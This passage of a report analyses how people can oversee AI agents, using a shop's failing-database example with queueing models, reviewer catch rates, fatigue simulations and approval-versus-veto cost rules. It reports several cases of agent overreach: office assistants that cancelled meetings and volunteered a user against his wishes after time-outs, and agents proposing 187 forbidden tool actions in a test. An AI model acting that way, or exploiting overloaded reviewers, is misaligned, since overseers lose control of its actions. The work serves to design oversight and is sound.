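The best time to show the advice may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under the timer, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others were about as accurate either way, but faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, so the shop should check whether its own engineers differ in this way before giving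 them different screens.

### A longer review is not always a better one

More time helped Rastogi's participants, but taking longer doesn't guarantee a better check. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose imaginary creatures from pictures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 pictures. For one group, the disease was life-threatening and a bonus of £4.50 seemed to depend on their accuracy. For the other, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50.

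People in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis (d = 0.44, a medium effect), yet they followed wrong advice more often (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect) and were no more accurate. Johnson also looked at cases where a person's own earlier diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong. Spending one standard deviation longer on a picture roughly tripled the odds of keeping the right answer in the low-stakes group, but the estimates imply that it made no difference in the high-stakes group. People chose how long to take and may have spent longest on the pictures that confused them most, so the experiment doesn't show what a longer time limit would have done. Still, the results show that the shop can't assume a reviewer was careful just because the review took a long time.

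### Why these results can't be copied to an approval gate

In all of these experiments, people answered a question with advice or help from an AI. No one had to approve or refuse an action that an agent was about to take, and that job differs in ways that could change the results.

A pathologist can form an estimate from the tissue without the AI, but an engineer who has just reached a screen may not yet have any opinion about the database to compare with the agent's proposal. The laboratory tasks also put nearly everything a person needed on the screen, while the evidence about a failing database may be spread across several systems.

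Approving and refusing also have unequal consequences for the engineer, whereas in the laboratory every answer takes the same effort. Approving the switch may end the outage, but after a refusal the database is still failing and someone has to find another solution. This probably pushes a tired engineer toward approval, an effect the experiments did not test.

Mistakes are also likely to be rarer at work than in the experiments, most of which had at least a quarter of the advice poor. An engineer who has seen 50 sensible proposals in a row may look less closely at the next one. The direction of the effects may well carry over to approvals, but a catch rate of 48% for student grades doesn't predict the rate for database switches, so the shop has to measure that itself.

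### How to measure catch rate against review time

The shop can adapt Rastogi and colleagues' design. An engineer collects past situations in which the right decision is now known, such as old database failures with their graphs and logs. The reviewer sees a correct proposal for most of them and, for the rest, a wrong one that a competent engineer could recognise as wrong with enough time. Each reviewer judges a mixture of both at several time limits and never sees the same situation twice.

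The order of the time limits should vary between reviewers, so that practice doesn't favour one limit. Testing short and long limits on different days is also safer, because Swaroop's participants kept hurrying after the timer had gone.

The shop then plots the catch rate and the rate of wrongful refusals (the share of good actions that reviewers refuse) against review time. It needs both, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. It also needs to count separately the cases in which time runs out, because getting no response blocks an action at an approval gate but allows it in a veto window. The same answers can therefore produce different curves for the two methods.

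The following results are invented. They assume that engineers review 200 proposed database switches at each time limit, and that 20 of the 200 are wrong.

| Review time | Catch rate | Wrongful refusals | Wrong switches approved | Good switches refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40% | 30% | 12 | 54 |
| 1 minute | 55% | 20% | 9 | 36 |
| 2 minutes | 70% | 10% | 6 | 18 |
| 4 minutes | 85% | 5% | 3 | 9 |
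| 8 minutes | 90% | 5% | 2 | 9 |

The curves are steep at first and nearly flat after four minutes. To see whether a review is better than letting the agent act alone, the shop can compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the rate of wrongful refusals, a review is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × harm of a wrong switch > (1 − *p*) × *r* × harm of refusing a good one.

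When engineers have 30 seconds to review a switch, they stop 8 wrong switches and refuse 54 good ones. This does more good than harm only if a wrong switch is more than 6.75 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With two minutes, they stop 14 and refuse 18, so a wrong switch only has to be about 1.3 times as bad. A very quick check can therefore be worse than none, even though it catches 40% of the mistakes.

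This comparison leaves out the harm done by waiting. Suppose the main database is down during every review, so the shop loses 20 orders a minute. Over the 200 proposals, extending the review from one minute to two loses another 4,000 orders and prevents 21 mistakes (3 wrong approvals and 18 wrongful refusals), or about 190 orders lost per mistake prevented. Extending it from two minutes to four loses another 8,000 orders and prevents 12 mistakes, or about 670 orders each. Switching to a copy that is half an hour behind loses 600 orders. The first extension is probably worth it when the copy is that far behind, but whether the second is worth it depends on how much worse it is to lose an order after the customer has paid.

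Real results will be much noisier. If the true catch rate is 70% and the shop tests it with 20 wrong proposals, the measured rate could easily fall between 50% and 90%. With 100 wrong proposals, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%. Rastogi and colleagues had 94 judgments of reversed predictions at each time limit, and their estimate of the effect of time was still imprecise. A shop with five engineers will have to pool their answers, and it may learn more by dividing those answers between two time limits than among five.

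The measured catch rate will probably also be too high, because reviewers who know they are taking a test will look for planted mistakes. The shop should therefore treat the resulting curve as a best case. It should also keep wrong proposals in the minority. Rastogi and colleagues reversed only eight of the 36 predictions because they worried that people would stop trusting an AI that was often obviously wrong.

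Asking engineers whether they had enough time cannot replace this test. The pathologists rated their confidence in their AI-assisted estimates almost the same without the countdown (3.65 out of 5) as with it (3.63), even though the countdown changed how much they relied on the AI. Zhi and colleagues also found that people rated their own critical thinking about the same across conditions, even where their essay scores differed.

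## Work out how many decisions a reviewer can handle

An engineer who needs two minutes to judge a database switch can still miss a five-minute window if other requests are ahead of it. Time pressure comes from the volume of requests as well as from single urgent decisions. The experiments on hurried judgment gave people one case at a time, with no queue, so they didn't measure how long a request waits. The shop can estimate that wait from two numbers it already has or can easily collect.

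### The simplest queue

Suppose requests reach one reviewer at an average rate of λ per hour, and the reviewer can finish μ per hour when busy. As long as λ is smaller than μ, queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) gives

mean time to an answer = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

share of answers later than *T* = exp(−(μ − λ) × *T*).

Both formulas give the time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's decision, including the review itself. If an engineer takes one minute per request on average, μ is 60 requests an hour.

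| Requests per hour | Share of time the engineer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Later than 2 minutes | Later than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1.5 minutes | 26% | 4% |
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | 51% | 19% |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 85% | 66% |

The mean time to an answer depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ. Going from 20 requests to 40 halves the spare capacity and doubles the mean time. Going from 40 to 55 adds fewer requests but quadruples the mean time. At 60 or more, the engineer never catches up. Even with almost no other requests, about 14% of answers miss a two-minute window, because some reviews take longer than two minutes.

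*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, uses a version of this model that covers several reviewers. It concludes that an organisation can't decide when an agent must ask for help without also deciding how many people will answer. A stricter rule produces more requests, and when reviewers are near full capacity, a few more requests make the wait much longer.

### Uneven reviews and bursts of requests

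The formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. They also assume that most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that one person takes requests in order and works at the same speed all day. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any pattern of review times:

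mean wait before the review starts = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2 × mean review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. At 40 requests an hour, the exponential assumption (*c* = 1) gives a wait of two minutes. If every review took exactly one minute, the wait would be one minute. If the average stayed the same but very long reviews were more common than the exponential assumption implies, the wait would be more than two minutes.

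Mistakes can produce those long cases. Suppose one request in 50 ends in a wrong decision, which the same engineer then spends 30 minutes repairing. At 20 requests an hour, the average wait rises from half a minute to about seven and a half minutes, although the engineer is still busy only 53% of the time. A log of time spent on the approval screen would not include the repairs, because the engineer does them elsewhere.

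Bursts also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for clustered requests that replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how unevenly requests arrive. If that measure is 5, the wait at 40 requests an hour triples to six minutes. The engineer can still handle at most 60 an hour, so a shop that looks only at hourly totals won't see the problem.

Agents are likely to send requests in bursts because a single fault can affect many of them. If a network failure makes ten agents ask for help at once and a reviewer takes one minute per request, eight of the ten answers will miss a two-minute deadline, even if the reviewer gets no other requests that day.

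*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn by practising tasks, uses the time that one robot needed help to estimate that ten robots would keep a shared operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. But it cautions that these averages do not show the maximum number of robots that could need help at once or the longest they could wait.

### Careful reviews make the queue longer

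A longer review usually catches more mistakes, but it also delays every request behind it. The next table applies the shop's invented catch rates for database switches to every request. These rates rise from 40% for a 30-second review to 85% for a four-minute one. The table also assumes a five-minute veto window, so an answer that arrives after that can't stop a mistake. "Mistakes stopped" is the catch rate multiplied by the share of answers that arrive in time.

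| Average review | Late at 10 requests an hour | Mistakes stopped | Late at 20 requests an hour | Mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 minute | 2% | 54% | 4% | 53% |
| 2 minutes | 19% | 57% | 43% | 40% |
| 4 minutes | 66% | 29% | The queue keeps growing | – |

Two-minute reviews stop slightly more mistakes than one-minute reviews at 10 requests an hour, but far fewer at 20. The best review time therefore depends on the load, and an organization that doubles its number of agents may need to change its review time.

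Reviewers may check less of the work as their queue grows, even if nobody tells them to. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer checks a piece of AI work only if it seems risky enough to justify delaying everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, that threshold rises. In one example, risky work becomes more common, and the reviewer starts to pass anything with less than a 33% chance of error without checking it, compared with 11% before. The reviewer in the model skips checks because that is the sensible response to a long queue, not because of tiredness or bias. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from observing reviewers, but if the model is right, telling people to be more careful won't help much if the queue stays the same.

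### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have studied this question for more than 20 years, using a measure called fan-out. It estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again:

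fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort.

If one of the shop's agents works for 19 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute to review, the fan-out is 20. But 20 such agents would fill all of the engineer's time, since each needs one minute in every 20. If the gaps and the reviews vary randomly, as in the simple queue, the average time to an answer is about four minutes with 20 agents and 1.7 minutes with ten. This time doesn't grow without limit because each agent stops working and sending requests while it waits. If agents continued with other tasks and sent more requests while waiting, it could.

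Fan-out was designed to measure whether robots stay productive, and a robot that stops in front of a tree loses only time. But the shop loses 20 orders a minute while an agent waits for permission to switch a failing database. The shop should therefore treat fan-out as an upper limit and use the decision window to find a lower limit.

Interaction effort also tends to grow with the number of robots. After finishing with one, the person has to choose the next, work out what is happening to it, plan a response and give the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out what is happening probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. This is harder when the robots differ, because the person must also remember what each kind can do. An engineer can probably supervise more agents if they all look after similar servers.

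Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The researchers recorded three kinds of delay. People took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem once they had selected a drone, and drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the person dealt with another. The longest delay, at 264 seconds, came from people not realising that a drone needed them. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision aid. The drop was smallest for an aid that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

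Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough. The large share of unnoticed problems should still concern the shop, because a queue model counts only the requests that somebody has seen. An agent that sends an alert when it needs help should reduce this delay, but not for problems it misses itself.

One of the decision aids highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but people became so absorbed in fixing the schedule that they neglected the drones. A screen that shows an engineer the whole queue could have the same effect if it prompts constant rearranging.

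How much a reviewer can handle also depends on how well their trust in the agents matches the agents' abilities. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas both overestimated how many robots people managed, and the error grew as people misjudged the robots' abilities more. Checking a reliable agent every five minutes uses up time that other agents need, and leaving an unreliable one alone for an hour can let its mistakes go unnoticed.

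The shop can measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can handle, counting at intervals how many are working acceptably, and averaging the counts. With agents, the shop should run this test on simulated servers and also record how many requests miss their decision windows.

### A simulation of a reviewer who tires

In the queue model, the hundredth review is assumed to be as good as the first. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and asks how many of an agent's actions a person should review if each review makes the next one a little worse.

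Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a software package or deploying code to a test server. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. In the simulation, the agent escalated every action above a threshold to the reviewer and carried out the rest, so a lower threshold meant more requests.

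The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a set capacity. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach 20% at the 65th review. Dangerous actions, which here include those that needed approval, can get through because the agent never asked for approval or because the tired reviewer missed them.

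| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Escalation rate that lets the least danger through | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy in the simulation leaves roughly a third of the actions unreviewed. Those actions have the lowest risk scores, and reviewing them would use up attention that the riskier ones need. When Turan left fatigue out and treated missed dangers as far worse than false alarms, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

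Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the result follows from it. With a capacity of 125, the reviewer would never tire and escalating everything would be best. The curve also doesn't let the reviewer recover after a break, as a real one presumably would. The danger percentages are high partly because Turan chose many hard cases, and would be higher still if fresh reviewers made mistakes, as real ones do. The labels are also one person's judgments. When a language model labelled the same actions while playing three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

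If reviewers get worse as they review more, unnecessary requests lower the quality of later reviews even when there is no queue. That reasoning is useful to the shop, but it shouldn't copy the 64% or the 72%. It can measure how much its own reviewers decline over a long approval session by planting known mistakes at different points in a shift.

### Set a ceiling for each reviewer and grade

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, for each level of risk and for a set period. The shop can calculate a first version by turning the queue formula around. If it accepts a share *q* of late answers, the highest rate of requests is

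λ = μ − ln(1 ÷ *q*) ÷ *T*.

The reviewer's total workload sets a second limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The ceiling on decisions should be the lower of the two limits. The table below uses invented review times, allows 10% of answers to be late, and assumes each kind of request is the engineer's only work.

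| Action | Average review | Decision window | Limit from late answers, per hour | Limit from 70% busy time, per hour | Ceiling per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 10 minutes | Days | Almost 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Restart a server | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 46 | 42 | 42 |
| Block traffic in a suspected attack | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 50 | 84 | 50 |
| Switch the customer database to a standby copy | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 | 21 | 2 |

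The ceiling for the database switch is only two an hour because a two-minute review in a five-minute window leaves just three minutes for a request to wait. All of these figures assume that the engineer is already at the screen. An engineer who needs three minutes to get there uses up that waiting time and can't reliably review even one switch before the window closes.

When one person handles several kinds of request, the order matters. A traffic block that arrives during a ten-minute review of backups will be late unless it can interrupt. Suppose an engineer receives 40 one-minute requests an hour, two of them traffic blocks. If the blocks wait their turn, 51% miss the two-minute window, compared with about 15% if they interrupt. Interrupting delays the answers to other requests by only a few seconds on average. These figures leave out the time the engineer needs to get back into the interrupted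 review, which would be much longer for a complicated one.

The shop should compare these ceilings with the number of requests in its busiest hours, since averages hide bursts. It also needs to count false alarms, which add up quickly when most actions are harmless. If the agents take 1,000 harmless actions an hour and a filter wrongly flags 2% of them, the engineer gets 20 unnecessary requests an hour, as many as in the first row of the queue table.

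### Decide in advance what gives way

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an organisation three options when reviewers have more decisions than they can handle: slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. If the organisation hasn't chosen one beforehand, reviewers will probably cope by reading less.

Slowing the agents down works when their own pace determines how many requests they make. An agent tidying up old backups, for example, can wait until tomorrow. Slowing down doesn't help when an attack or a failing disk causes the requests, because they keep coming however slowly the agent works. In that case, pausing low-priority work helps by leaving more room in the queue for urgent requests. The pause has to come between tasks, because pausing an agent that has just taken a database offline would create an emergency.

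A second reviewer helps more if both people take requests from the same queue. With 40 requests an hour that each take a minute to review, the share of answers that take more than two minutes falls from 51% to 17%. If each person has a separate queue with half of the requests, it falls only to 26%. But the second person has to be available when the burst arrives, and the shop must have decided in advance whom to call when the first reviewer is busy.

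Agents can also ask less often. *SARC* suggests telling an agent about the rules while it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a person. It argues that halving the number of requests can help an overloaded team more than hiring. In the simple model, cutting 40 requests to 20 still leaves 26% of answers late. Adding a second reviewer on a shared queue leaves fewer late, though probably at a higher cost. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots learn to consider the length of the queue when deciding whether to interrupt the operator. The shop could let its agent do this for restarts, where a mistake does little harm, but a long queue is a poor reason for the agent to stop asking about database switches.

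The shop also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. *SARC* requires the system to refuse them, because approving them automatically would remove the check when the reviewer is overloaded. In its example, the system refuses a purchase order of at least €50,000 if nobody responds within ten minutes. Refusal is also right for deleting backups, but less clearly right for the database switch, where it prolongs the outage. The shop should therefore keep enough spare capacity that requests for the switch rarely go unanswered.

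None of these measures keeps up with steady growth. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which models an institution that reviews submissions, shows that if demand grows at a constant rate while review capacity stays fixed, the share that people can review must fall toward zero. A shop whose reviewers can just handle today's requests will be able to review only half once the number doubles, and a quarter once it doubles again. The shop can watch for this by tracking the age of the oldest waiting request, the time reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent. If the queue stays short only because reviews are getting quicker, the load may already be too high.

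## Choose between prior approval, a veto window, later review and fixed limits

Asking a person to approve each action first prevents some mistakes but delays every action. Once the shop knows how long its reviewers take and how many mistakes they catch, it can estimate whether the delay is worth it.

### When prior approval is worth the wait

The estimate needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
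- *L* is the loss if the agent takes a wrong action.
- *c* is the cost of each minute's delay.
- *w* is the wait in minutes before the reviewer starts.
- *t* is the review time in minutes.
- *d*(*t*) is the catch rate for a review of that length.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer removes a share *d*(*t*) of that loss, but the action waits *w* + *t* minutes. Prior approval therefore pays when

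*d*(*t*) × *p* × *L* > *c* × (*w* + *t*).

For the database switch, suppose that an order is worth $100, so an outage that stops 20 orders a minute costs $2,000 a minute. Suppose also that a wrong switch costs $200,000. The shop would lose about that much if the standby copy were 20 minutes behind and each of the 400 lost orders did five times as much harm as an order it never received. An engineer on duty starts reviewing the switch after one minute and takes three minutes. In the shop's invented test results, a three-minute review would catch 70% to 85% of wrong switches. Those results are a best case, so the shop assumes 60%.

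| Chance that the switch is wrong | Cost if the agent acts alone | Cost of delay with approval | Cost of missed mistakes with approval | Total with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |

The two options cost the same when *p* is about 6.7%. Below that, approval loses money even though the engineer catches most of the mistakes. For example, if *p* is 5%, the engineer stops three wrong switches out of every 100, which saves $600,000, but the reviews add 400 minutes of outage, which cost $800,000.

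Wrongful refusals add to the cost of approval. If *r* is their rate and *F* is the cost of each one, approval pays when

*d*(*t*) × *p* × *L* > *c* × (*w* + *t*) + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *F*.

Suppose the engineer refuses 7.5% of good switches and each refusal costs $10,000 by leaving the database down for another five minutes. That adds about $700 to the cost of approval and raises the break-even point to about 7.2%.

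The rule applies only if the wait and the review fit into the decision window. *L* should be the extra loss from a wrong switch compared with whatever the engineer would do instead, because refusing the switch doesn't repair the database.

### When to stop reviewing

If we ignore wrongful refusals, another minute of review is worthwhile only if it raises the catch rate by more than *c* ÷ (*p* × *L*). That threshold is 10 percentage points for a switch with a 10% chance of being wrong, and 20 points for one with a 5% chance.

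The next table scales the shop's test results down to match the 60% assumption and includes the cost of wrongful refusals.

| Review time | Catch rate | Wrongful refusals | Cost per switch if *p* is 5% | Cost per switch if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 minute | 43% | 20% | $11,600 | $17,200 |
| 2 minutes | 54% | 10% | $11,550 | $16,100 |
| 3 minutes | 60% | 7.5% | $12,700 | $16,700 |
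| 4 minutes | 66% | 5% | $13,900 | $17,250 |

At 10%, two minutes is the best review time. The third minute prevents about $1,400 of mistakes and wrongful refusals but costs $2,000. At 5%, none of these reviews is worth its delay.

Deleting old backups is different because waiting does almost no harm. The engineer can keep reading until it stops helping, since a longer review only takes up their time and delays other requests in the queue.

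### A veto window needs someone watching

With a veto window, the delay is fixed, but the protection depends on whether anyone is looking. If the window lasts *v* minutes and a reviewer watches a share *a* of the time, the expected cost is

*c* × *v* + (1 − *a* × *d*) × *p* × *L*.

A two-minute veto window that someone watches half the time costs $4,000 in delay and $7,000 in missed mistakes when *p* is 5%. The window has half the delay of prior approval and half the protection, so its $11,000 total is halfway between the cost of prior approval and the cost of letting the agent act alone. On these figures, the window is never the cheapest choice.

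The veto window becomes the cheapest option if someone is nearly always watching. With a reviewer present 90% of the time, the cost falls to $8,600, since nobody has to be fetched. For the window to cost less than letting the agent act alone at 5%, a reviewer must be watching about two-thirds of the time. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes a reviewer can catch in two minutes what the earlier example allowed three minutes to catch. With a 54% catch rate, the required share rises to about three-quarters.

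Air-defence crews supervise some weapons through vetoes, but their job is to watch, whereas an engineer on call may be asleep. The shop could have the agent ask the engineer to confirm they are present, such as by pressing a key, and use a veto window only if they do. An engineer who agrees with the action can also end the window early to reduce the delay.

### Make the mistake cheaper, or the wait

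The shop can also reduce *L* to $40,000 by keeping the failed database's disks until someone has recovered the missing orders. At 5%, acting alone then costs $2,000, compared with $5,400 for the veto window and $8,800 for prior approval, so the agent should switch at once and let the engineer check afterwards. Being able to undo most of the damage saves far more here than a better reviewer would.

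Later review needs its own deadline. If one traffic block in five is wrong, checking every block after ten minutes instead of eight hours cuts the expected loss per block from $48,000 to $1,000.

An autonomy limit reduces *L* by stopping the agent from acting alone when a mistake would be most expensive. Each minute that the standby copy is behind puts about $10,000 of orders at risk. If the agent may switch without asking only when the copy is less than two minutes behind, a wrong switch costs at most $20,000. With a 5% chance that the switch is wrong, the expected loss is at most $1,000.

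Fixed limits also work when nobody is watching the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a prototype in which software between the agent and its tools can allow an action, block it, alter it or send it to a person. In 75 runs, the researchers deliberately showed the agents tools they weren't permitted to use. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions, and the software stopped all of them. A script approved every request for human review, so the test provides no evidence about human reviewers. Limits on permissions and budgets are also easy to enforce, but it is much harder to write a limit that determines whether an action serves the application's purpose.

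A holding action reduces *c* instead. It is a reversible step that limits harm while a person decides and lengthens the decision window. When the database fails, for example, the agent could keep the shop's pages running and store new orders in a separate queue. If this cuts the cost of the outage to $500 a minute, prior approval at 5% costs $6,000, compared with $10,000 for acting alone. The break-even point falls from 6.7% to 1.7%, and the engineer has time for a longer review.

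The agent can usually act first if the shop can make a mistake recoverable, but it should usually ask first if the shop can only reduce the harm from waiting. A holding action still needs its own grade because it can also go wrong. For example, the shop might sell out-of-stock goods through the order queue.

### Earlier theories of when a machine should ask

Researchers described these forms of control long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the person does the whole job, and at the highest, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 to 7 correspond to prior approval, a veto window and later review. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6, it informs the person in time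 to stop it, and at level 7, it acts and then reports what it did.

The scale is useful for describing a system but not for choosing a level, because it doesn't account for the harm a mistake or a minute's delay would cause. A higher level also isn't always riskier. An agent that restarts servers at level 7 may do less harm than one that deletes backups at level 5 when the reviewer is tired.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule for choosing. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. Acting beats doing nothing when the probability is above

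harm of an unwanted action ÷ (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one).

Asking a human adds a middle option, whose result is rarely the best but never the worst. The values below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the program does | Value if the user wants the calendar | Value if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Opens it | 1 | 0 |

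With these values, LookOut should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 75%, and act above 75%. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing becomes worse and the threshold for acting falls.

Horvitz's rule applies to one action at a time. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant that followed it and still sent too many suggestions, because each suggestion is more annoying when more of them arrive together. The developers added a limit of one suggestion a minute. Asking likewise becomes more burdensome for the shop as the queue grows.

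The rule also leaves out what happens when the person takes too long to answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, ran into that problem with office assistants at a research institute in California. Each researcher had a software assistant that could move meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The first version learned from the user's past choices when to decide and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant decided by itself. Four failures followed:

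- An assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- When a time-out forced a choice, another assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- After a time-out, one volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The researchers replaced the time-out with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences such as asking the user, delaying the meeting to buy time, asking again and then deciding. The assistant compares strategies by the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer at each moment, and the harm done by waiting and by buying time. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and waiting forever scored −277, deciding alone scored 14.8, and asking and later taking the decision back scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away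 from the department, asking first was no better than deciding alone, and adding a delay made the result worse.

Ten people used the system over seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the four failures. The study had no comparison group, and a badly timed meeting is a much smaller problem than a lost database. Still, the failures show the risk of a fixed time-out that hands a decision to whoever is less able to make it.

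### What the agent should do if nobody answers

For each action, the shop has to decide in advance whether the agent will go ahead, wait or take a stopgap measure if the reviewer doesn't respond.

Acting after an unanswered request combines the cost of waiting with the risk of an unchecked decision. If nobody watches the two-minute veto window, the database switch costs $14,000 at 5%, compared with $10,000 if the agent acts immediately. A veto window makes sense only if a reviewer is likely to be watching or the delay costs almost nothing.

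Waiting for an answer is safe when nothing gets worse in the meantime. If the user ignored LookOut, it displayed an apology and closed, which was harmless because the user could still open the calendar. For a failing database, half an hour without an answer costs $60,000, or $15,000 if orders are queued in the meantime.

In the model by Scerri and colleagues, an assistant that has asked a person to decide should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment. If each minute of delay does the same harm and the person is equally likely to answer at any moment, this comparison never changes, so an assistant that was right to ask should keep waiting. Elapsed time matters only if it makes an answer less likely or further delay more harmful.

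When *p* is 10%, the engineer's three-minute review prevents $12,000 of expected losses, which equals the cost of six minutes of outage. The review itself takes three of those minutes, so the agent should wait only while it expects the engineer to start within the other three, and not at all if the engineer's phone is off.

A holding action is most useful when the chance of a prompt answer is neither very high nor very low, because an engineer who is already opening the screen doesn't need the extra time and an unreachable one won't use it. Holding actions also need a maximum number of renewals, or the agent may keep delaying, as the office assistant did with its 50 short delays. The later version of the assistant in effect allowed no more than three.

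A traffic block can be a holding action if it expires automatically. For example, the agent could block the suspicious addresses for ten minutes and call an engineer. If no engineer responds, a mistaken block still ends after ten minutes.

### Should some decisions always stay with a person?

All of this assumes that the least demanding form of control is the right one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rejects that assumption for fully autonomous agents, which it defines as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. It compares benefits and risks under 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

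In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. Multiplying the loss from a nuclear war by a guessed probability wouldn't have been a sensible way to decide whether having people check was worth the delay. For weapons, there is also the moral objection that a person should be responsible for a decision to kill, regardless of error rates.

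One reply is that the 2025 paper permits more than its title suggests. It accepts semi-autonomous agents and says that a person who decides which functions an agent has keeps some control. The shop's agent could switch the database within a limit and still be acceptable under this position. An agent that can write and run any command is much closer to what the paper opposes.

Another reply is that a person with no time to judge doesn't really control the decision. In 1980, people had separate sources of evidence and enough time to compare them. If either is missing, leaving the decision to a person may only make them the one to blame. If an action is too serious to leave to the agent and too urgent for a person to review, the shop should forbid it and prepare a holding action.

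*Regulating AI Agents* points out that human oversight can impose significant costs and undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work by themselves. Supporters of full autonomy argue that machines could compensate for human error and irrationality. The 2025 paper argues that people should still keep some control, even of an artificial general intelligence, but it doesn't show that human control prevents more harm than it causes in each case.

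The cost rule treats the catch rate as fixed, so it misses one effect. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper cites Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. An agent that handles every easy switch alone may lower the engineer's catch rate for the hard ones. The paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which takes less work than approving everything.

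The objection best supports a short list of bans that the shop applies before it calculates anything. For example, the shop might never let its agent delete the last copy of customer data, however good the agent's record becomes. Users of the office assistants could likewise forbid an action outright, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the assistant then chose the best remaining strategy.

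### How uncertain the figures are for a new agent

The choice for the database switch depends on whether *p* is above or below about 7%, which the shop won't know for a new agent. If three of 60 proposals are wrong, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Even with no mistakes, the shop would need about 45 proposals to be reasonably sure that *p* is below 6.7%.

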